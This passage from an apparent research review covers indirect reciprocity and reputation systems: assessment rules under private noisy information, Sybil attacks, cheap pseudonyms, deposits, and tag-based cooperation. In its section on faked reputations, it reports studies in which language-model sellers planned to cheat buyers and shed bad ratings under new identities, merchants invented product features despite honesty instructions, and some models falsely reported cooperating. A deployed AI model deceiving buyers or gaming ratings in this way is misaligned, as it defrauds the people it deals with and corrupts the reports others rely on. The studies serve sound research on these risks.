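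The group could have recovered. If B had been the donor in game 2, it would have helped someone A thought was good, and A would have changed its mind about B. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) proved that N stern judges return to full agreement after one error with probability 1 − 1/N if everyone sees every game and no further errors occur. One misperception therefore leads to a permanent split one time in four with four agents, and one time in 50 with 50 agents. The probability takes this form because each change of opinion is as likely to reduce the disagreement as to increase it, so the process is a fair random walk that starts one step from recovery and N − 1 steps from the split.

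According to *We both think you did wrong* (2023), a single disagreement is enough to make all opinions bad or random, even without further errors. Under the proof's assumptions, however, the damage is more limited because the other agents keep their good opinions of one another.

Simple standing repairs disagreements more easily because it labels a donor good for helping anyone. In game 2, A would have kept its good opinion of C, whatever it thought of B. Hilbe and colleagues proved that a population of N agents using this rule always recovers, after at most N + 7 games on average. For 50 agents, that is at most 57 games, whereas stern judges don't always recover and take about 175 games when they do.

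Neither is fast enough if errors are common. When about 45 of 50 agents see each game and 5 per cent of them misperceive it, every game produces about two new errors.

### Why stern judging ends in random opinions

Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, proved that exactly half of all opinions end up good in a very large population of stern judges if they make assessment errors at any positive rate, however small. The same happens without assessment errors if some agents miss some games. If everyone instead sees every game and judges without error, and donors fail to give intended help 1 per cent of the time, about 99 per cent of opinions are good.

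Two stern judges who see the same act disagree about the donor exactly when they already disagree about the recipient. If the donor helps, the judge who thinks well of the recipient approves and the other disapproves. If the donor refuses, they swap verdicts and still disagree. Uchida and Sasaki point out that the rule therefore cannot repair a mismatch.

Let d be the chance that two observers disagree about a random agent, and e the chance that exactly one of them makes an error when judging a donor. An error turns agreement into disagreement or the other way round, so the chance that they disagree about the newly judged donor is

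d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e = d + e(1 − 2d)

This is larger than d until d reaches one half, when two observers agree only as often as two coin tosses do.

Uchida and Sasaki also simulated 100 agents who saw 99 per cent of games and made errors in 1 per cent of their judgements. After 50 games the agents still mostly agreed, but after 5,000 their opinions were completely disordered. By the formula, the errors alone would have raised disagreement to about 43 per cent by then.

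Following the rule then gives an agent no advantage in reputation, because half the population approves of a defector and half approves of a rule-follower. The defector earns b/2 per pair of games, one as donor and one as recipient, while the rule-follower earns b/2 − c/2.

### Which rules kept some cooperation

Hilbe and colleagues also simulated all of the leading eight. In their main simulations, 50 agents played a donation game with b = 5c. The donor and the recipient always learned what the donor had done, and every other agent had a 90 per cent chance of learning it. Anyone who learned it misperceived it 5 per cent of the time. They ran up to two million games with fixed strategies to find each strategy's average payoff, then let agents copy more successful strategies and, very rarely, try a random one.

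Each rule competed only with agents that always cooperated and agents that always defected. The table shows the three judgements on which the eight rules differ and how much of the time agents used each strategy except unconditional cooperation, which makes up the rest.

| Rule | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | Use of the rule | Use of constant defection |
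|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Good | Good | Bad | 30.0% | 65.8% |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | 89.1% | 10.6% |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad | 24.4% | 70.1% |
| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | 50.0% | 50.0% |

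L3 to L6 failed because they label a bad donor good for refusing a bad recipient. Defectors can therefore earn good labels by refusing one another, and this becomes easier as their numbers grow. In a population split equally among rule-followers, cooperators and defectors, rule-followers judged defectors good from 31 per cent of the time (L3 and L4) to 50 per cent (L6). Once everyone defected, agents with these rules had almost no chance of taking over again. This explains why simple standing did badly even though it repairs disagreements well.

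L8 has the opposite problem. Its followers eventually considered everyone bad and never cooperated, so they earned the same as defectors. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) uses a different model and finds that L8 splits a society into many antagonistic groups and produces the least cooperation of the eight norms.

With L1 and L7, the population cycled. Unconditional cooperators replaced the rule-followers, defectors replaced the cooperators, and rule-followers eventually replaced the defectors. Defection was the most stable of the three, so cooperation never lasted.

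Only consistent standing competed well. Like stern judging, it always gives a donor exactly one way to earn a good label, but when two bad agents meet, it requires the donor to help. Even so, average cooperation rarely exceeded 65 per cent. When the whole population followed consistent standing, cooperation fell below 70 per cent once the error rate exceeded 5 per cent, even if everyone saw every game. Hilbe and colleagues also found that agents whose strategy differed from consistent standing in a single entry may be able to invade.

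### Whether cooperation can be stable at all

In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023), Fujimoto and Ohtsuki calculated how many agents think well of each individual, whereas simulations cover only the settings that researchers try. They used a method from their earlier paper, *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2022). They tested which of the 16 assessment rules that depend only on the donor's action and the recipient's label could resist invasion by each of the other 15. Their calculation is an approximation for large populations, which they checked against simulations with 10,000 agents.

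Simple standing can be stable, but stern judging never is. With an error rate of 2 per cent, followers of simple standing help in about 96 per cent of games. About 98 per cent of the population approves of most of these followers, and about 4 per cent approves of most defectors, so reputation still distinguishes the two groups. Shunning can also be stable, but only in a narrow range of conditions and with very little cooperation.

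This seems to contradict the simulations, in which simple standing almost disappeared. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki explain that they asked whether an established population can resist a few invaders, while Hilbe and colleagues measured which strategies last in a finite population where chance matters. In the simulations, the rule seems to have been lost in two steps. A single unconditional cooperator took over a population using simple standing about 10 per cent of the time, five times as often as expected by chance alone, and a single defector took over a population of unconditional cooperators about 67 per cent of the time.

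*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) derives the condition under which unconditional cooperators can invade. Suppose everyone sees every game and errors occur at a low rate μ. An agent using simple standing helps in a share 1 − 2μ of its games, and a share 1 − 2μ of the others approve of it. For an agent that always helps, the share who approve is 1 − μ. This agent gives up 2μc more and gains μb more, so it does better if b exceeds 2c. Simple standing is therefore stable only if b lies between about c and 2c, which excludes the standard game, b = 3c.

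Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, however, found simple standing stable at b = 3c with an error rate of 10 per cent. Their result differs because the invaders in their model never help unconditionally. Even an agent that rates everyone good sometimes makes an assessment error and refuses to help, so it gains less from its generosity than one that helps regardless of reputation. Whether simple standing is stable in the standard game therefore depends on whether unconditional helpers can appear.

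The other six of the leading eight norms are harder to analyse. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) extends the method to all eight by also tracking what each agent thinks of itself.

### How much agreement cooperation needs

Murase and Hilbe argue that the conflicting results depend on a single quantity, how much opinions agree. They measure it as the probability that one agent thinks well of a third agent, given that another agent does. Under public assessment this probability is 1. If opinions are independent, it equals the share of good opinions in the population.

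No cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable when agents' opinions are independent, as they are when only one agent observes each game and nobody talks. Suppose Alice is deciding whether to help Bob while Charlie watches. Alice would like to act on Charlie's opinion of Bob, because that determines how Charlie will judge her. But she can't infer his opinion from her own, so she gains nothing by treating good and bad recipients differently. Her best policy is to help everyone if being labeled good is worth more to her than what she gives up by helping, and nobody if it isn't. The proof doesn't rule out stable mixtures of several strategies.

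Gossip can bring opinions closer together. In a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues, which Murase and Hilbe analyse, agents first form opinions from separate games. Then a randomly chosen agent adopts a second agent's opinion of a third, and this step repeats. The more often it repeats, the more the agents agree.

Even stern judging becomes stable with enough gossip. Murase and Hilbe's formulas show how much agreement is needed in the standard game with an error rate of 2 per cent: when an agent thinks well of someone, at least about 67 per cent of the others must agree. Only 50 per cent agree if everyone sees every game but nobody gossips. With just enough gossip to make stern judging stable, agents cooperate about 60 per cent of the time, and gossiping five times as long raises this to about 94 per cent.

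The amount of communication needed grows with the population. To reach the threshold, each opinion has to be replaced about five times between rounds of observation in a group of 50, but about 100 times in a group of 1,000. Murase and Hilbe likewise suggest that the difficulty of aligning opinions limits the size of cooperative groups. They also note that synchronising opinions may itself lower payoffs, and that the invaders in their model act differently from the rest of the population but judge others by the same rules.

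Observers can agree and still be wrong. If C and D adopted A's mistaken opinion of B after the first game, all three would agree, but they would refuse to help B even though B had earned their help. The model also assumes that agents report their opinions honestly, which real agents may not do.

### Forgiving, grading and pleasing

Generosity can stop a disagreement without communication. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* distinguishes two forms. With generosity in action, an agent sometimes helps a recipient it considers bad. If A had done so in game 3, the others would have kept their good opinions of A. With generosity in assessment, an observer sometimes labels a donor good when the rule would label the donor bad, as A could have done with C in game 2.

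Both forms of forgiveness have drawbacks. Forgiving in action makes a bad label less harmful, which weakens the reason to cooperate. Suppose only one agent observes each game, and agents use image scoring but help bad recipients with probability g. In the standard game with an error rate of 2 per cent, a good label is worth less than the cost of helping if g exceeds about 0.65. Below that value, an agent does best by helping everyone. At exactly that value, all strategies earn the same, so defectors can drift in. Forgiving in assessment can create the disagreement it is meant to fix, because an observer that randomly pardons a donor disagrees with those that didn't.

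Graded reputations, the remedy examined in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, make single errors less important. Suppose, for example, that scores run from 0 to 5, rise by 1 for each act of help and fall by 1 for each refusal, and that agents help anyone with a score of at least 3. A would lower B's score from 5 to 4 in the first game and still help B in the third, so the others would have no reason to think badly of A. But a defector that started with 5 could also refuse three times before losing anyone's help.

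*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) models this cost mathematically, with reputation and help each measured on a continuous scale. If reputations respond less to what agents do, or help responds less to reputation, cooperation needs a higher ratio of b to c to remain stable. Missing some games mainly affects how quickly opinions settle. The result covers only small departures from a population in which everyone has a good reputation. According to the paper, keeping exact scores for everyone would also be too demanding for people.

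An agent can also act on its observers' opinions instead of its own. Marcus Krellner and The Anh Han call this "pleasing" and report that it increases cooperation under private assessment. In game 3, A would help B because C and D think well of B, and all three would keep their good opinions of A. This solves Alice's problem only if she can find out what her observers think. A would also have to help B even if A alone had correctly seen B cheat.

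### What this means for learning agents

Several experiments with learning agents, such as those of Anastassacos, García and their colleagues, avoid the problem by making reputations public. In LR2, Ren and colleagues also penalised scoring networks when their scores differed, so training brought the scores closer together.

Agents in Leung and colleagues' Observer Model kept private notes and still cooperated, but the notes were accurate and recorded only each agent's last move. Recording a move without judging it doesn't require an opinion of the recipient, so an outdated note about one agent cannot distort an observer's notes about others. Baker's agents also formed private opinions, but only in groups of three.

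None of these experiments combined private labels, misperceived acts and an assessment rule that depends on the recipient's reputation. The evolutionary results suggest that in such a setting, a payoff-driven learner should learn to defect among stern judges whose opinions have become random, even if everyone else still followed the rule. Cooperating would bring it no more help than defecting. Under simple standing, cooperating would still bring more help, but in the standard game the learner could earn slightly more by helping everyone, including defectors. It might never learn this, because it would rarely meet a bad recipient.

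## When reputations are faked

Observers' honest mistakes can undermine cooperation, and some agents will also falsify reputations on purpose. An agent can lie about others, trade praise with an accomplice, pose as several agents, replace an identity that has a bad reputation with a new one, or earn a good reputation in order to cheat once. Economists and computer scientists have proved limits on how well reputation systems can resist some of these tricks. Few experiments have studied learning agents that can cheat in these ways, and the main ones use language models instead of reinforcement learners.

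### Lies about others

Suppose that, in the donation game, each recipient announces whether its donor helped, and everyone believes the announcement. A share x of recipients always announce the opposite of what happened. A donor that helps then gets a good label with probability 1 − x, and a donor that refuses gets one with probability x. Helping raises the chance of a good label by 1 − 2x. If a label lasts until the donor next needs help, helping pays when

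(1 − 2x)b > c

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation stops being worthwhile once a third of recipients lie. Liars do less damage if they only slander, reporting every donor as a defector, or only flatter, reporting every donor as a cooperator. In either case, helping raises a donor's chance of a good label by 1 − x, where x is the share of recipients who lie, so cooperation remains worthwhile until x reaches two thirds.

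Honest errors would do as much harm as lies if they were equally frequent, but a liar can aim all its lies at one victim. In the 2020 partner-selection experiment, where records were accurate, an agent with a bad record was selected about 0.9 fewer times per round, a loss of about 2.7 points. If a rival could cause that loss by lying, the lost selections would be shared among the other 19 agents, and the rival would gain only about 0.14 points. If only two sellers competed for the same buyers, the liar would gain all the business its victim lost.

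In the donation game itself, recipients have as little to gain from their reports as the Q-learners had from the labels they gave one another. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that cooperation can be an equilibrium if recipients gossip about their donors and the discount factor is at least c/b. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, as it is with public labels, and cooperation collapses if all recipients send untruthful messages.

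### Accomplices and invented agents

Suppose agents help anyone whose reports are at least half favourable. If a defector refuses ten recipients and gets ten bad reports, an accomplice can cancel them with ten false good ones. The defector still gets 3 as a recipient and never gives up 1 as a donor, so it gains 3 per pair of games, compared with 2 for an honest agent.

Counting each reporter only once would stop this, because the accomplice could then supply only one good report against ten bad ones. But if new identities are easy to create, the defector can create ten accomplices. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack.

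Accurate records don't prevent faking either. In the 2020 experiment, only an agent's last move was visible, so an owner with two agents could have one cheat a stranger and then cooperate with the other. The record would then accurately show the cheater's last move as cooperation.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, asked which ways of calculating reputation can resist such attacks. They treat the agents and their dealings as a fixed network, and a reputation function uses the network to give each agent a score. In Traupman's definition, the function is symmetric if renaming the agents leaves the scores unchanged. Counting favourable reports and averaging them are both symmetric. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function is Sybilproof, except trivial ones that give every agent the same score.

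In a copying attack, the attacker creates one fake identity for every agent in the network and links the fakes to one another exactly as the originals are linked. Because the fakes and the originals have the same pattern of links, a symmetric reputation function gives each fake the same score as its original. The attacker then controls an agent rated as highly as the most trusted one, without having helped anyone.

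The result assumes that identities are free, that their owner can invent dealings between them, and that the function uses only the network. It doesn't cover systems that charge for identities or check who owns them.

Some asymmetric reputation functions resist Sybil attacks. They calculate reputation from one observer's position, for example by measuring how much trust can flow from the observer to another agent. Suppose the observer trusts Helen up to 5 units, and Helen trusts the attacker up to 1 unit. The attacker creates 100 identities and gives each of them 1,000 units of trust. Only 1 unit of the observer's trust can reach any of these identities, because all of it has to pass through Helen's link to the attacker.

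This protects each identity's score but not necessarily the total across identities. If a score of 1 is enough to get a favour, 100 identities can ask for 100 favours, unless the system counts each one against Helen's link. This matters in networks where agents do work for one another, such as file-sharing networks. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stronger requirements for such networks than Cheng and Friedman's. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a trade-off between resisting Sybil attacks, working in many settings and doing without a trusted party.

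This protection also hurts honest newcomers, who score zero, just like fakes, if they have no link to anyone the observer trusts. Two observers with different contacts will also give the same agent different scores, which brings back the disagreements of private assessment.

### Swapping a bad name for a new one

An agent that can freely change its name can escape a bad reputation without accomplices. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation is possible when players can do this. In each period of their model, players meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1, so mutual cooperation earns each player 1. A fraction α of the players then leaves for good, and the same number of new players arrives. Everyone can see the complete and accurate history of every name, but not who is using the name.

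If names are permanent, players can punish a defector by defecting against it once in the next period. The defector gains 1 immediately but loses 2 from the punishment if it is still in the game. If players can freely change names, the defector can return as an apparent newcomer and avoid the punishment. If everyone trusts newcomers, the defector can earn 2 in every period, while honest players earn 1.

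Players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any defection. That works in theory, but a single mistake then ends cooperation for everyone. With 1,000 players who each make a mistake once in 1,000 moves, the chance of at least one mistake in a given period is 63 per cent.

Friedman and Resnick's alternative is to make newcomers pay dues. A newcomer cooperates with an established player, and the established player defects with probability q. The newcomer then gets −1 instead of 1, while the established player gets 2 instead of 1. An established player can therefore expect to earn q(2 − α) more per period than a newcomer. A player that defects and changes its name gains 1 now and loses this advantage in the next period, provided it is still playing, which has probability 1 − α. The dues deter it if

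q ≥ 1 / [(1 − α)(2 − α)]

The table gives the results for the smallest sufficient q in a large population without mistakes.

| Average stay | Chance q that an established player defects against a newcomer | Newcomer's payoff in its first period | Established player's payoff per period | Average over all players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 periods | 69% | −0.11 | 1.14 | 0.89 |
| 10 periods | 58% | −0.05 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
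| 50 periods | 52% | −0.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better than the value in the last column, 1 − α/(2 − α). Established players must earn enough more than newcomers to make a name worth keeping. Letting established players exploit newcomers is the least wasteful way to do this, because they gain part of what the newcomers lose. Having everyone start with low stakes would waste more.

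The proof requires a population large enough, relative to the error rate, that someone errs in almost every period. It also requires α below 0.3, players who don't know when they will leave, and free names. The model assumes a perfect public record, so false reports would add to this loss. The theorem concerns equilibria and doesn't predict whether learning agents will arrive at the dues. The closest learned example is the agents that could not recognise strangers and came to defect at first meetings, although in that case both partners lost and neither collected dues.

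In the model in Kim and Murase's *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025), donors sometimes cannot find out a recipient's reputation. The paper shows that a stable norm with full cooperation must require donors to help these unknown recipients. Chance decides who is unknown in the model, but an agent that could make itself unknown by changing its name would always receive help and never have to give any. Costly punishment of bad recipients makes cooperation easier to sustain in the model, but it would not affect this agent, because donors would never see it labelled bad.

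### Earning a reputation to spend it

A cheat can also trade honestly until it has a good reputation, then exploit it. Suppose an established seller receives orders worth 100 each period and keeps 10 as profit. If it takes the money once and delivers nothing, it earns 100 instead of 10. It then starts again under a new name and earns nothing for T periods, until buyers trust it. Cheating gains 90 and costs 10T in lost profit, so it pays if rebuilding the reputation takes fewer than nine periods.

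A better reputation doesn't necessarily make cheating less likely. If it doubles a seller's orders, the seller has twice as much to lose by cheating and twice as much to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) builds its theory around this double effect. In its model, an agent's rating and the length of its track record determine how much business others entrust to it. At any time, the agent can pay for good service and keep its reputation, or take part of the value it holds and restart from a worse position. Reputation alone is a weak deterrent if the agent can soon win back its customers and nobody can hold its owner responsible.

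They apply the theory to AI agents that trade on blockchains, where anyone can create an identity. A proposed standard, ERC-8004, gives these agents public registries of identity and reputation, but an owner can escape its history by abandoning the identity and creating a new one.

Reputation cannot deter a seller that already plans to leave the market. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of eBay in which negative feedback on sellers rose by 44 per cent before they left.

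### What language-model agents do when they can cheat

Lei and colleagues simulated a ten-round market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by the language model GPT-4o. They repeated the simulation five times. Sellers could make good products at a cost of 4 or poor ones at a cost of 2, and could advertise either kind as good. Prices were fixed at 8 for products advertised as good and 3 for the rest. Sellers therefore earned 6 by selling a poor product as good, 4 by selling a good product honestly, and 1 by selling a poor product honestly. Buyers rated sellers after each purchase.

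Before sellers acted, the researchers questioned them about their plans and looked for five ways of exploiting the rating system.

| Planned exploitation | Rate |
|---|---|
| Cheat near the end, when ratings no longer matter | 100% |
| Return under a new identity to shed bad ratings | 63.4% |
| Cheat early, before any ratings appear | 43.4% |
| Earn ratings on cheap goods, then cheat on expensive ones | 23.2% |
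| Cheat while recent bad ratings are still invisible | 16.2% |

Nobody had told the sellers to do any of this. But the 63.4 per cent figure measures only stated intentions. Lei and colleagues mention that some sellers actually returned under new identities, but the figure does not show how many. The sellers also cheated far less than they could have, with about 46 of 357 sales per run, or 13 per cent, being fraudulent.

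The market is also a poor test of whether reputation can keep sellers honest. Buyers had so much money that they bought every product on offer, so no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating. Cheating on every item was the most profitable strategy throughout, and the honest sales reflect the model's tendencies more than the rating system.

Zhu and colleagues tested faked reputations more directly. Their agents, built on eight language models, read public gossip about one another before deciding whether to help. In one test, the researchers added two accomplices that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most of the models, the regular agents still earned more than the accomplices. The regular agents compared the gossip with their own experience, discounted the false criticism and helped the accomplices less.

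In another test, donors could report on their own behaviour, so they could claim help they had not given. Strong reasoning models mostly cooperated and reported honestly. Some weaker models defected and claimed to have cooperated, which lowered their own payoffs in the long run. In the collusion test, the accomplices followed a script, so it measures how well agents resist faked gossip but does not show whether they would learn to organise it themselves.

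Reinforcement learners would be a harder test, because they would try false reports and name changes by chance and repeat whichever increased their reward. None of the reinforcement-learning experiments described so far gave agents both these options and a reason to use them.

### Weighting and confirming reports

*Revisiting Gossip Protocols* (2025) suggests that software agents filter gossip by discounting reports from peers that have often been wrong and by believing a claim only after hearing it from several others.

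Suppose a report from an agent in good standing counts as 1, and a report from a known cheat as 0.1. If ten known cheats praise one another, their reports together count no more than one report from an agent in good standing. An attacker could use new names instead, so newcomers' reports would have to count for little as well. Established agents could then cheat honest newcomers with little risk, because the newcomers' complaints would carry little weight. Successful slander also makes the victim's own reports count for less, since it lowers the victim's reputation.

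If agents believe a claim only after three reports, it takes three accomplices to ruin an honest agent's reputation. But if the recipient is the only witness to each game, a real cheat can refuse two recipients before the third report exposes it. With b = 3, those two victims lose 6 points between them. The rule also fails once there are as many accomplices as required reports, and fake identities make that number easy to reach.

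### Making entry expensive

An entry fee can replace the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, so that nobody has to mistreat newcomers. The fee fails if players value money differently. If players stay ten periods on average and a rich player feels the loss of money a hundredth as strongly as a poor one does, the fee has to be at least 111 to deter the rich player from defecting and buying a new name. A poor player can expect to earn only 10 in total, so it would stay out. If the fee were 10, the rich player would gain 1 from each defection and feel the fee as a loss of only 0.1.

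Other systems require effort, either computation or a test that is hard for programs to pass. This effort is wasted when the participant is honest, and a test designed to keep programs out is no use if the honest participants are programs.

A deposit that agents forfeit if they cheat is cheaper for honest agents than a fee of the same size, since they get it back. In the earlier example, suppose the seller can rebuild its reputation in three periods. Cheating gains 90 and costs 30 in lost profit, so a deposit above 60 would deter it. If tying up money costs 1 per cent per period, a deposit of 60 costs the honest seller 0.6 per period, or 6 per cent of its profit. A seller about to leave the market has no future profit to lose, so its deposit would have to exceed 90. Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits also make honest business more expensive, which can change how much effort an honest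 agent puts into its service.

### Checking claims and identities

In a second version of their market, Lei and colleagues let sellers back an individual claim that a product was good with a deposit of 8. A buyer could pay 1 to challenge the claim and would receive the deposit if it was false. A successful challenge turned the cheat's profit of 6 into a loss of 2. Cheating on a backed product earns less than honestly selling a good one if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

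Fraudulent sales fell from about 46 to 14 per run, while total sales rose from 357 to 462. Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains almost doubled. But when the researchers told sellers they faced a price war, fraud was about as common with deposits as without them.

Honest sellers seem to have paid very little for this protection, possibly because of the design. Each seller had a budget of 18 per round and made more than three good products at a cost of 4 each, which left too little for even one deposit of 8. The deposits therefore probably did not come out of the budget. If they had, a seller could have afforded a deposit on only one good product per round, instead of making four.

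Such a challenge requires somebody to establish the truth. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform whose only evidence is customers' complaints, some of them mistaken. Under competitive pressure, its language-model merchants invented product features in 63 to 80 per cent of listings, even when instructed to be honest.

If the platform lowers a merchant's reputation in proportion to complaints, honest merchants lose reputation too. Suppose 5 per cent of satisfied customers complain by mistake, reputation recovers by a tenth of the missing amount each round, and the penalty is half the complaint rate. An honest merchant's reputation then settles at 0.75 instead of 1. Yang and colleagues avoid this by ignoring complaint rates below a threshold slightly above the usual rate of mistakes. Above the threshold, the penalty grows with the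 merchant's reputation, because they assume buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely.

A threshold also leaves room for some lies. With a threshold of 7.5 per cent, and half of misled customers complaining, a merchant could mislead about 5 or 6 per cent of its customers without penalty. Yang and colleagues report that their rule withstands attempts to exploit this. But merchants became more honest mainly when the program also prompted them to reconsider their behaviour after their rating fell. An owner that profits from lying could leave this prompt out.

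An intermediary can check identities without making them public. Friedman and Resnick propose that it certify one pseudonym per person for each community. It signs the pseudonym cryptographically without seeing it, much like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so it knows who has a certificate but not which name belongs to whom. Players distrust anyone without a certificate, newcomers no longer have to pay dues, and almost full cooperation becomes an equilibrium again.

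Honest players give up the option of a fresh start, which matters if slander gave them a bad name. They also have to prove their identity to the intermediary, and if they use the certificate at once, the intermediary can guess their pseudonym from the timing. For software agents, the certificate would have to belong to the owner, since a program can be copied.

### Trusting only one's own experience

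An agent that ignores gossip cannot be misled by slander or false praise. But it has to be cheated by another agent before it learns that the agent cheats. In a population of 20 with the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, a defector could cheat each of the other 19 agents once, each time gaining 1 point compared with mutual cooperation while the victim loses 3. Under the partner-selection rules, agents that relied only on their own games cooperated less than 20 per cent of the time, so in that setting ignoring others' information did more harm than most lies could.

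Experience is more useful for checking gossip, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. No pair meets twice in their donation game, so an agent cannot predict its next partner's behavior from its own experience. But if an agent helps a recipient who then reports that the agent refused, the agent knows that the recipient's other reports are suspect. This check takes time to become useful, and it works only as long as the liar keeps the same name.

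## Tags and favouritism towards one's own group

An agent that meets a stranger may have no record of the stranger's past behaviour and no gossip about it, but it can often notice a tag, such as an accent, a badge or a team colour. In several models, agents that help only those with similar tags maintain a good deal of cooperation.

### Helping those with a similar tag

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, simulated 100 agents. Each had a tag, which was a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance of at least 0. In every generation, each agent had three chances to donate to a randomly chosen agent, with b = 1 and c = 0.1. Agent A donated to agent B only if

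|A's tag − B's tag| ≤ A's tolerance

Agents remembered nothing about one another. After each generation, every agent compared its score with that of another agent chosen at random and, if the other had done better, copied both its tag and its tolerance. Each copied trait then had a 10 per cent chance of mutating.

Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, agents donated 73.6 per cent of the time. In a typical run, the least tolerant agents did best at first because they received help from tolerant agents and gave little. By generation 70, the donation rate had fallen from 67 to 43 per cent. But a few agents with similar tags happened to help one another, and others copied them. Soon 75 to 80 per cent of the population had tags within one another's tolerance.

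The tag is informative here because agents copy it together with the tolerance. Two agents with nearly the same tag have probably copied the same successful agent, so each is likely to help the other. Agents still meet partners at random, but most help goes to agents that also help others.

This link breaks from time to time. Suppose the members of the main cluster have tags of 0.500 and tolerances of 0.020, and a mutant appears with a tag of 0.515 and a tolerance of 0.005. They all help the mutant but get no help from it. A member earns about 3 × (1 − 0.1) = 2.7 per generation, and the mutant earns 3. As the mutant is copied, its copies help one another and refuse the old cluster, which dies out. The donation rate drops and then recovers. Tolerance later drifts upwards again, and another such mutant takes over.

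Cooperation also depended on how often agents met and on the cost of helping, c. With one or two chances to donate per generation, the donation rate stayed below 5 per cent. With three chances, it was 73.5 per cent at c = 0.3, 60.1 per cent at c = 0.4 and 24.7 per cent at c = 0.5. The cost in the standard game, where b = 3c, falls between 0.3 and 0.4.

### Agents that could not refuse their own kind

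Because tolerance could not fall below 0, agents with identical tags always had to help each other, so the mutant's copies could exploit the old cluster but not one another. Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt objected to this restriction in 2002. When they let tolerance fall very slightly below 0, so that an agent could refuse everyone, the donation rate dropped to about 1.5 per cent.

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, conceded that their agents always donated to others with an identical tag, but rejected the critics' conclusion that similarity does not breed cooperation. Later simulations partly supported both sides. When agents dealt only with their two nearest neighbours on a ring, they donated 56 per cent of the time even if they were free to refuse others with identical tags, and about 85 per cent when mutations were rarer. However, donation fell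 to 16 per cent when a mutation could switch helping off, and to zero when mutation could not switch it back on. Tags therefore support cooperation only when cheats cannot carry them for long.

### Favouritism on a grid

In Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod's 2006 model, each agent had one of four markers and two inherited strategies, one for neighbours with its own marker and one for all others. The agents lived on a grid of 50 by 50 squares and played the standard game with their immediate neighbours. Helping lowered an agent's chance of reproducing by 0.01 and raised the neighbour's by 0.03. Offspring appeared on an empty square next to the parent, and each trait mutated with probability 0.005. Agents that helped only those with their own marker came to dominate the population.

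Local reproduction explains most of this result. In a replication, about 75 per cent of neighbours were relatives, meaning they descended from the same immigrant to the grid. Of neighbours with the same marker, 89 per cent were relatives, and 95 per cent of neighbouring relatives had the same marker. Agents that favoured their group were therefore mostly helping their kin.

| Set-up | Result |
|---|---|
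| Grid with local reproduction, no markers | 80% help their neighbours |
| Four markers, four random partners per round, no grid | 86% help nobody, 10% help only their own group |

Placing offspring on random squares also gave results much like those without a grid. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* finds that more cooperation evolves when the model has no groups. The grid produces the cooperation, and the marker lets agents exclude non-relatives from it. If offspring changed marker 30 per cent of the time, agents that helped everyone overtook those that favoured their group.

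### What a tag is worth as information

In these models agents inherit or copy their favouritism, but an agent could also calculate that it is worthwhile. Under the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, a cooperator gets 3 from a partner who cooperates and 0 from one who defects. Suppose 80 per cent of its own group and 50 per cent of the other group cooperate. It then gets 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 on average from a stranger in its own group and 1.5 from an outsider. If it knows nothing else about potential partners, it does better on average by choosing its own group, although this excludes the half of the other group that would have cooperated.

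If each candidate also has a record that is correct with probability a, an agent may have to choose between an outsider with a good record and a member of its own group with a bad one. The odds that the outsider cooperates are a/(1 − a). The odds for the group member are 4(1 − a)/a, because they start at 80 to 20. The outsider is the better choice if a exceeds two thirds.

| Record correct | Outsider with a good record cooperates | Group member with a bad record cooperates |
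|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 73% |
| 90% | 90% | 31% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

If missing information were the only reason to discriminate, favouritism would shrink as records improved and vanish once they were perfect.

### Learners that could see both reputation and group

Smit and Santos split Q-learners into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5. Each agent had a public label, which was wrong only 1 per cent of the time. Donors saw the recipient's label and whether the recipient belonged to their own group. The assessment rule could judge conduct within a group by a different standard from conduct between groups.

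Smit and Santos measured fairness as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group, so 1 means equality. For each rule, the table compares the most cooperative stable outcome their analysis predicted with the Q-learners' average behaviour over 50 runs, at b = 10c.

| Rule within groups | Rule between groups | Cooperation, predicted | Cooperation, learned | Fairness, predicted | Fairness, learned |
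|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Stern judging | 97% | 65% | 1.00 | 0.91 |
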